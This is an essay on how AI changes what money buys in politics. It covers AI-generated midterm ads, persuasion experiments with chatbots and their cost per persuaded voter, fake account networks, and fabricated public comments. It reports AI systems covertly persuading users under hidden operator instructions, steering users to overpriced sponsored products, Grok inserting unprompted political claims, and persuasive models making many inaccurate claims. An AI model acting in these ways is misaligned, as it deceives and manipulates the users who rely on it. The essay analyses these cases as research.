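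The audience has the most at stake, especially people in the position of Thomas Christiano's Employees. The high price of persuasion never protected them very well, since advertisers could always afford to reach them. Christiano puts more hope in unions, which give workers a reason to learn about politics and colleagues to discuss it with. He cites studies which found that union members knew more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs, and that politicians, who usually favour the wealthy, did so less in districts with many union members. Cheaper persuasion need not remove this protection, because it doesn't depend on persuasion being expensive, but many workers have no union to provide it.

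## What money buys in attention

AI lets campaigns produce far more messages for voters who have no more time than before, so attention may become a campaign's main expense.

Suppose voters in a city will watch a million political advertisements before an election, and ten campaigns have $100,000 each. Each spends $30,000 on making its advertisements and $70,000 on showing them. Together they pay $700,000 for the million slots, so a slot costs 70 cents and each campaign gets 100,000. If AI makes production free for one campaign, it can spend its full $100,000 on slots. The price rises to 73 cents, and that campaign gets about 137,000 slots while its rivals get 96,000 each. Once all ten have AI, a slot costs $1 and each campaign gets 100,000 again, so the $300,000 they saved on production goes to the owners of the slots.

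Free production also lets in campaigns that couldn't afford $30,000 to make an advertisement. If ten newcomers with $10,000 each join the bidding, the price of a slot rises to $1.10. Each newcomer gets about 9,000 slots, and each older campaign drops to about 91,000. In practice, prices wouldn't follow political budgets so closely, because shops and car makers bid for the same slots and sellers can fit more advertisements into an hour. But viewers who see more advertisements will probably pay less attention to each one.

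Better advertisements can raise the price of advertising slots too. Axios reported that some Republican campaigns use Aaru, a company that simulates pools of voters with AI agents to predict how real voters will respond to an advertisement. Suppose a campaign will pay $500 for an extra vote, and one viewer in a thousand changes their vote. Each viewer is worth 50 cents to the campaign. If testing doubles the success rate, each viewer is worth $1, but rivals with the same tools will also bid up to $1, so much of the benefit goes to whoever sells the slot.

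### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-generated ads grew rapidly in the November 2026 midterm elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that puts the total at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was very low. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of it that year, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

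The group published several counts during 2026, including one in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

| Count published | Advertisements found | Spending on them | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | about $610,000 |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | about $490,000 |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | about $620,000 |

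To find the advertisements, researchers followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and looked for AI visuals and deepfakes. They then took spending estimates for each one from AdImpact, a firm that tracks advertising. They missed many uses of AI, since a script written by a chatbot looks like any other script. But they counted all the spending on an advertisement even if AI had only enhanced it.

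The $187 million is likewise what advertisers spent on promotion. It doesn't measure how many votes the advertisements won or how much money AI saved. If AI saved $30,000 on an advertisement that cost $620,000 to show, the campaign's total bill fell by less than 5%.

The $187 million for the whole cycle is also modest compared with other political advertising. In the two weeks to October 11, Senate races alone drew $267 million in advertising for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). The $187 million is about 40% of that two-week total.

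The election results can't easily show whether AI advertisements worked better than others. About 90% of the AI advertisements Poynter counted came from Republican-affiliated groups, so comparing candidates who used them with candidates who didn't would mostly mean comparing Republicans with Democrats. A fair test would compare two versions of the same script, one made with AI and one with a film crew, shown to randomly chosen households on equal budgets.

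More limited tests have had mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that 800 participants, shown pairs of advertisements with one by an AI and one by a human, preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. But the researchers already had the participants' attention, and people who like an advertisement may not act on it.

When the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but were less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A label may therefore gain a buyer attention while making the video less persuasive. Labels made no difference to the written policy messages in the experiment PsyPost described, so the reaction may be specific to video. Most voters would not have seen a label anyway,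 because only 27% of the advertisements in Wesleyan's October count carried one.

Some of these advertisements may not have been meant to persuade. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a video from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders. In an Ohio video, an AI-generated Sherrod Brown turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. Rahmanan suggests that getting people to watch and share such videos has become as important as changing their minds.

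A video that people share gets attention its maker hasn't paid for. This was true long before AI. Lyndon Johnson's campaign paid to show *Daisy*, its 1964 advertisement about nuclear war, only once, and people still discuss it. Paxton had a reason to want free attention. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on his race between September 8 and 27, but apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with his party, he spent almost nothing.

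Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton was taking an unnecessary risk, because voters in both parties distrust AI and he could have just quoted his opponent. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that a video can have a lasting emotional effect even on viewers who know it is fake. Both spoke to Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), before anyone had voted.

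FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos spread mainly among online influencers who already support the candidate. The videos can then bring in followers and donations from all over the country, which are useful but don't win a city's mayoral race. In that case the campaign has turned attention back into money, which it must still find a way to turn into votes.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

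People who ask an AI assistant a question are waiting for the answer, so an advertiser who appears in it doesn't have to interrupt them. The advertiser could pay for a good position among the options the assistant lists, or for the assistant to argue in the advertiser's favour.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares prominent placement with active persuasion in shopping experiments. In one version, a chatbot listed sponsored products first but described them neutrally. In another, it encouraged people to choose them, and 61.2% did. Substantially fewer did when the products were only listed first, whether in the chat or in an ordinary search. Persuasion still beat placement when the researchers warned people and labelled the products as sponsored. A seller therefore gains much more from an assistant's advocacy than from prominent placement.

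Operators seem able to get AI assistants to promote sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which an operator gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper's own trials on ten open models produced a result close to that test's main estimate. Users can protect themselves with a 30-token prompt (roughly two dozen words) that asks for a table, but only people who suspect a sponsor are likely to try it.

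Political advertisers have a harder problem, because people often ask assistants what to buy but rarely how to vote. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A sponsor with access to a million conversations would find about 100 asking for voting advice. These figures appear in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which tested whether an assistant could raise a political subject by itself.

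Velez and colleagues built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, recruited 3,160 people in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The researchers chose this policy because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, and because few Americans have firm views on it.

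Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people it was supposed to persuade had never seen the message. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen it. Other subjects would have been harder to introduce, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

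Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight effect. A single open conversation about the policy moved support by 21 points.

The scarcity of openings explains only part of the gap. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many of the arguments as those with the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no sign that they changed their views more. A passing mention, typically about 54 words long, in an answer about something else may be too weak. A political buyer would get more from an open conversation, but someone has to persuade people to start one. Chen and colleagues spent $3.63 on advertising for each conversation.

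The experiment probably represents a cautious operator fairly well. A company might do better by training its model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions. The company could also make the model more forceful, but users would be more likely to notice.

### Publishing material for assistants to repeat

A buyer who can't pay an assistant's owner can try to influence what the assistant reads. Many assistants answer questions about current events by searching the web and summarising a few pages. A campaign can publish pages that answer likely questions in plain language and hope the assistant uses them. If it does, the user gets the campaign's account in the assistant's words, perhaps without noticing where it came from. The campaign then gains the user's attention and some of the trust they place in the assistant.

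Clement's *Political Ads for Bots?* reports a prediction by political media buyers that as much as half of campaign advertising budgets could go towards influencing AI agents and other automated systems by 2032. That would be up to $10 billion in a $20 billion election cycle. The category is broad and includes the software that ranks social media posts. The forecast comes from people who would handle the money, so it reflects what they hope to sell and doesn't establish whether such advertising works.

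Higher Ground Labs' work on California's primary suggested that publishing web pages for AI assistants to use as sources can help small campaigns until their rivals do the same. A candidate for a county board may at first have written the only page about the race. But an answer can draw on only a few pages, so once every candidate publishes fifty, they will start paying specialists who know how assistants select sources.

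Political groups may also try to look like independent sources. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news outlet, spent months watching several local news sites to find out whether AI bots were running them. One site had published stories under the names of at least three journalists who hadn't written them. A political group could fill a similar site with articles about a planning dispute, and an AI assistant might treat them as local reporting.

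Velez and colleagues think that feeding an assistant biased sources might have a larger effect than their secret instructions did, but their experiment didn't test this. Such material matters only when a user asks about the subject, so their figures still imply a limit on how many people it could reach. In a close local race, though, a few hundred voters who ask an assistant about the candidates could be enough to change the result.

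### Networks of AI-run accounts

Social media sites tend to show a post to more people if it gets many replies and shares. Someone who controls hundreds of accounts can therefore get attention for a post without buying an advertisement. They give each account a name, a town and some hobbies, use a language model to write ordinary posts for a few months, and then have all the accounts reply to the same video.

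Writing used to be a large part of the cost of running fake accounts. If 500 accounts each post ten times a day and a person can write 200 posts a day, the operator needs 25 writers. At a tenth of a cent per post, a model can write the same 5,000 posts for $5 a day. The operator still has to open the accounts and keep the site from detecting them. AI helps more with avoiding detection, since varied and fluent posts are harder to recognise as the work of one person.

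Someone who pays for a network of fake accounts gets a higher position in people's feeds and the appearance of popularity, but has no contract with the site. If the site discovers the network, it can delete it overnight, whereas a shop that pays for an advertisement can complain if the site doesn't show it. The return on a fake network is also hard for outsiders to measure, because operators have good reason to keep their results secret and a site can only study the networks it catches.

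When rivals use networks of fake accounts, people without one may lose the most. Suppose a site ranks posts by replies, and residents' post about a flood risk gets 40 from neighbours. Two developers post about competing projects, and each gets 10 real replies and 500 from its own accounts. Neither developer has gained on the other, but both now rank above the residents. The site earns nothing directly from the fake accounts, so it has less reason to tolerate them than it would a bidding war for advertising slots.

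### Who collects the money

Most of the money campaigns spend on showing advertisements goes to companies that already have an audience. Partway through the 2026 election cycle, political advertisers had spent $1.7 billion, including about $500 million on streaming services and apps, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. These figures exclude payments to Meta, Google, Snapchat and X, which the group counts separately. If cheap production leads campaigns to bid more for the same slots, these companies will earn more whichever candidate wins.

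The owners of AI assistants help decide what money can buy. An owner could refuse all political business, sell labelled advertisements beside the assistant's answers, or sell the answers themselves. With the same technology, a donor with $50 million would have quite different amounts of influence in each case. If one writer or canvasser turns down a rich buyer, the buyer can usually hire another. But if most voters use the same two or three assistants, a refusal by their owners is much harder to get around.

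Chatbot owners don't need anyone's permission to promote a view through their own product. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were so clumsy that people noticed at once. Velez and colleagues' assistant was far more discreet, but its users still rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated the ordinary version, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't send measurably fewer messages during the experiment, though the researchers were paying them to take part.

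Fear of losing users therefore gives an owner a reason to refuse political money, but a large enough offer could outweigh it. If an assistant has 100 million users who each bring in $20 a year, and selling its answers to a campaign would drive away 1% of them, the owner would lose $20 million a year. Accepting $5 million wouldn't be worth it, but accepting $50 million might be, and a billionaire could pay that much while a residents' group never could.

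## What money buys in changed opinions

Once a buyer has found someone willing to talk, the chatbot still has to change that person's mind. Researchers have tested how well chatbots do this with more than 100,000 people, and paid nearly all of them to take part. The results therefore show how these conversations affect people who have already agreed to them.

### How far one conversation moves people

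In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. On average they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

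A shift of 9.4 points on this scale doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Everyone could move from 30 to 39 and still disagree with the statement. A campaign that wants votes needs to know how many people went from disagreeing to agreeing.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to measuring that. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump said they would after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot. A pro-Harris chatbot won over one in 21 of those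 who had said they would not vote for her. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten participants said they would change their vote.

The gap between countries fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why general-election campaigns persuade so few people, since most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump by 2024. But the three countries differ in many other ways.

Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts the pro-Harris chatbot's effect at about four times that of a typical advertisement. Lin and colleagues took their advertisement figures from earlier experiments with other participants, so the comparison is rough. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

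In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised the share of people who agreed by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

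Chatbots no longer tied with advertisements when Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people for their 2026 benchmark. On college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, and both figures are smaller than the chatbots' effect.

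The chatbots also had much more time with each person than the advertisement did. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while the advertisement lasted less than a minute. A campaign that could hold a viewer's attention for as long as a chatbot does could show several advertisements in that time.

### Larger models, training, prompts and personal data

A buyer could spend money in several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much persuasion each one adds, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

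| What the buyer pays for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A model trained with ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.32 |
| The same software, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
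| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |

All of these gains except the 0.26 are statistically significant. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about equal in size and differed in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. That difference had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in computing, which the researchers estimate would add 3.19 points. A campaign can't order new post-training from OpenAI, but it can choose whichever model currently persuades best.

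Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model selected which one to send.

Personal data did little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave them people's ages, party loyalties and explanations of their own views, and no method of using this information added as much as one point. A company that holds detailed files on voters can still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

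The instruction to use facts is the cheapest item in the table, since it is only a few lines of text. It raised persuasion by 27% compared with telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that drew on psychological theory, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. When Chen and colleagues tried the instruction to use facts on newer models in their benchmark, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT-5 only about half as persuasive. A campaign would therefore have to test instructions on whichever model it uses, which is affordable because each test needs only a few hundred participants.

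A human writer might turn down a persuasion job, but the models in the benchmark argued the side the researchers assigned them in every conversation except one, in which Claude set out both sides instead.

A campaign with little money can get much of this persuasive power from a small model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that can run on a good laptop, moved people's opinions by about 6 points on its own and about 9 with the reward model. With the reward model, it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but less persuasive than the March 2025 version, which moved opinions by nearly 12 points.

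Building the reward model is harder for a small group than running it. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A national party could afford that, but a residents' group would need somebody to release a finished copy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, withheld most of the transcripts from their later experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

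### What happens to accuracy

Fact-checking software and professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

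The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate and no less persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin and colleagues', told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

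A buyer who cares about accuracy therefore gives up little to get it, but listeners' reactions give the buyer no reason to care. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A false claim hurts the buyer later, if a reporter or a rival finds it.

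Rival buyers may not get equally accurate chatbots. In one analysis that Particle News mentions, chatbots arguing for the right made more inaccurate claims. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote in *Nature* that this can happen even when models are instructed to be truthful, because the models contain more information supporting some positions than others.

### Chatbots against people who persuade for a living

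The advertising experiments don't show whether a chatbot can replace a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing AI models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives the average shift in opinion on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

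| Persuader | Basic pay per hour | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | £12 | 4.7 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI models | none | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI by a statistically significant margin.

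A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a canvasser paid £140 an hour cost about £33 per conversation, ignoring gaps between conversations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation for computing. Even if a newer model cost ten times as much to run, using it instead of a canvasser would remove nearly all the labour cost of a persuasive text conversation and roughly double the effect. The canvassers were paid generously to make them try hard, so the saving at ordinary wages would be smaller.

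The AI's advantage came from writing a lot quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. They think the number of factual claims explains the advantage, because conversations with more claims persuaded people more, whether the AI or a human made them. But the limit changed the length and speed of everything the AI wrote, so it doesn't isolate the effect of facts. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger changes in opinion.

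This matters for campaigns that use text messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Tom Carroll of Convos thinks long political texts are finished, and that his firm recommends that its chatbots open with a sentence and a question. If the later replies are also short, chatbots may lose the advantage they had over skilled people in the experiments, though they would still be much cheaper.

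In a final experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. These sums are small, and people may be more careful with larger ones.

The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI may not be more persuasive than people the listener knows and trusts, such as the neighbours who volunteer for the union.

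### How long the change lasts

Most of the change disappears, though the speed depends on the study and the measure.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | one month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | five weeks | about 40% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | more than a month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | five to ten months | 14% |

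In the study by Chen and colleagues, agreement with the tuition policy fell from 13 points above the comparison group to 5 points above it. On an average of three questions about immigrants and college, 57% of the effect remained. The effect of the teacher's video faded at almost the same rate as the chatbot's, so fading isn't unique to AI.

The last row comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children gave no more to the charity than anyone else.

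A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, but that is when rivals compete hardest for the same voters. Someone who wants to change opinion for years would have to keep paying, contrary to the assumption in Kunievsky's model. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect than a single one, but these experiments didn't test that.

### The price of a changed mind

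The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the persuasion effect as a fraction. Chen and colleagues calculated this cost for three ways of finding people to talk to.

1. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, without offering payment. Each conversation cost $3.68, including $0.05 for computing.
2. They advertised it again and offered $1 for a conversation. Advertisements and gift cards cost $264.35 and produced 102 conversations, which with computing comes to $2.64 each.
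3. They estimated that a campaign could hire people on Prolific for $2.39 per conversation, including computing.

They then assumed that each conversation has the effect they measured after five weeks, about 5 percentage points. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74. The other two methods give $53 and $48.

For comparison, the researchers estimated the price of persuasion by conventional advertising. Campaign professionals told them that an unskippable YouTube advertisement cost about $50 per thousand showings in the 2024 election, or $0.05 each. The video had also produced a 5-point effect after five weeks, but the researchers had made people watch it and told them to pay attention, so they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in real life. The lowest answer was 1%, which leaves 0.05 points, or 0.0005 as a fraction. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives a price of $100.

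The comparison heavily favours the chatbot because it cuts the advertisement's effect by 99% without reducing the chatbot's. The typical expert thought 14% of the advertisement's effect would survive. On that estimate, the effect is 0.7 points and the cost is about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the chatbot's. Google's prices for these advertisements, between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand, would make the cost even lower. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest expert estimate because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. Those are good reasons to distrust the $7 figure, but they also apply to chatbots.

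The chatbot cost figures may be too low for two reasons. People recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did, so the survey may overstate how much the chatbot persuades them. A university placed the advertisements, and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors, so recruitment may cost other sponsors more. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter if the effect is half as large, if recruitment costs twice as much, or both.

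| Recruitment | Original | Half the effect | Double the recruitment cost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, unpaid | $74 | $147 | $146 | $293 |
| Meta, with $1 payment | $53 | $106 | $105 | $209 |
| Prolific | $48 | $96 | $95 | $189 |

Either change alone removes most or all of the chatbot's advantage over the $100 advertisement. The $1 payment also attracted some people who barely talked. Only 73 of the 102 wrote more than one message, and counting only them raises the original figure from $53 to $73.

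A text campaign can reach similar prices. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos held its Wisconsin conversations in under three weeks, texting about 110 voters for each one. If a text costs 3 cents, each conversation costs about $3.35, and a 5-point effect gives a price of $67 per persuaded voter. But many of these conversations may have been a single reply. If only exchanges of ten or more texts change minds, and 10 to 20% of conversations get that far, as at Vector Political, the price rises to between $335 and $670. The firms count replies and conversations, so their figures don't show where in this range the true price lies.

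The timing of the vote affects the cost of persuading a voter as much as recruitment does. A $3.68 conversation has an effect of 13 points immediately afterward, which works out to $28 per persuaded voter. If the vote is ten months later and only 14% of the effect remains, as in the 2026 follow-up, the cost is about $200.

These sums buy a changed opinion about college tuition, which few people will ever vote on directly. Changing which candidate someone plans to vote for costs more. At $3.68 per conversation, each switch to Harris that Briefly reports would cost $77, and each switch to Trump $129, even if every conversation was with someone who had planned to vote otherwise. If a third of the switches last a month, the prices rise to about $230 and $390. In Canada and Poland, the same reasoning gives about $37 at first and $110 after a month. Some people might have switched without the chatbot,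 in which case the true prices are higher.

Campaigns can also gain votes by getting existing supporters to the polls. VoteAmerica's *2017 Alabama special election SMS and direct mail mobilization* estimates that texts and letters produced extra votes at $40 to $73 each, without using AI or changing anyone's opinion. A voter who switches from the other candidate is worth two of these votes, because the rival also loses one. Even counted as two votes, a switch to Harris or Trump that lasted a month would cost more per vote.

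The better methods from the 2025 experiments would lower the $74 cost somewhat. An instruction that raised the effect by 27% would reduce it to $58. A model ten times as large might reduce it to about $71, even if the model cost ten times as much to run, because computing costs far less than recruitment. Personal data would be worth buying only if it cost less than about 17 cents per conversation.

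### Where the price has fallen

Costs fall most for buyers who would otherwise pay people to talk. America PAC's canvassing in Wisconsin cost about $21 per contact by the earlier estimate, while a chatbot conversation costs $3.68. Most of that $3.68 is spent on finding people, a cost that better models don't reduce. At $3.68 per conversation, the donors' fund and the union, with $1 million each, can each buy about 272,000 conversations. The union's 50,000 free conversations then put it 18% ahead, compared with 100% when a conversation costs $20. If a conversation with a trusted neighbour is worth two with a chatbot, the union's lead at the lower price is about 37%.

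For a buyer who would otherwise advertise, the price of persuasion may not have fallen, depending on how much of each method's effect remains outside a survey. A chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as one showing of an advertisement, so the chatbot has to keep 74 times as large a share of its effect to cost the same per persuaded voter. If advertisements keep 1% of their effect, chatbots must keep about 74% of theirs. If advertisements keep 14%, chatbots would cost more per persuaded voter even if they kept their full effect. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, an everyday assistant's occasional arguments moved opinion far less than an open conversation did, which suggests that much of a chatbot's effect can disappear.

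Chatbots can't yet reach the whole electorate at these prices either. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, CBS News reports, but too few people are willing to talk to them. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that if 130 million adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would persuade 57,000 people, about one in 2,300.

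Cheap persuasion therefore applies mainly to people who are willing to talk at length about an issue on which they have no settled view. Among them, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points for those who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points for those who knew more. A referendum on an unfamiliar question would have many such voters, more than a presidential election has. In Wisconsin, 99 in 100 voters didn't answer the chatbot's text, so a better argument could not have lowered the cost of persuading them.

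## What money buys in apparent public support

A buyer who wants a decision from a regulator or legislator doesn't always need to change anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 under favourable assumptions. In 2017, a campaign for American broadband companies spent about 49 cents on each comment that appeared to come from a citizen who already agreed with them. An official who receives such a comment can't tell whether anyone holds the opinion in it.

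### Why officials read letters as evidence

An official can learn from the facts and arguments in a letter, for example that the site of a proposed warehouse floods, and from the fact that somebody cared enough to write. The facts and arguments are equally useful whoever sends them. The effort of writing helps show how much people care about a bill, which is hard to find out otherwise, because a legislator can't ask 100,000 constituents about every bill and most of them would have no view. If a letter takes an hour to write, 200 letters show that at least 200 people thought the bill was worth an hour of their time. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University call this effort a strong signal of how much an issue matters, particularly when several constituents make the same points. The need for this effort also favoured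 groups like the union over groups like the donors' fund, which could buy advertisements more easily than it could find thousands of people willing to write.

The inference breaks down once somebody can produce letters without effort, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose an official thinks a proposal is equally likely to face wide opposition or very little. Wide opposition produces 500 letters and weak opposition produces 50, so an official who receives 500 can be sure that opposition is wide. Now suppose that when opposition is weak, there is a chance q that a company buys another 450 letters. An official who receives 500 should then put the probability of wide opposition at

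1 / (1 + q).

If companies buy letters half the time, receiving letters raises the official's estimate of the chance that public support is real to 67%. If companies always buy them, the estimate stays at 50%, where it was before any letters arrived. Genuine letters lose value along with the bought ones, as in Parsons's account of inflation.

Kreps is optimistic that officials will adapt, as they did to email. In *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), she suggests that the move from letters to email was a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. She is probably right about the sender's effort, which email reduced from an hour to a minute. But a person still has to send a template, so 500 template emails show that 500 people clicked a button. That evidence is lost if software also invents the senders.

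### The price of a fake comment before language models

American agencies must consider public comments when they make rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadband, planned to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband providers from blocking or slowing particular content, or charging extra to favour it. The commission received about 21.7 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law & Crime. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each.

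The coalition hired companies called lead generators to sign up real supporters for the campaign by offering gift cards and prize draws. James's report, quoted by Common Dreams (2021), found that nearly all of these companies "simply fabricated consumers' responses", using the names and personal details of real people without their knowledge. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

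America PAC had a similar problem with canvassers who claimed visits they never made. A buyer of comments has much less reason to check the work, because a faked comment adds to the total just as a real one does, while a faked visit wins no votes.

On the other side, a college student who supported net neutrality used an automated script to submit about 7 million fake comments. One person with some programming skill nearly matched the number of comments from a $4.2 million campaign.

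The comments probably did not change the decision. According to Fortune (2021), internal documents described the aim as giving the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai already wanted to repeal the rules, so the most the campaign could give him was apparent public support to cite. Kreps and Kriner write that the government foiled the manipulation because it was easy to detect, but the commission repealed the rules anyway.

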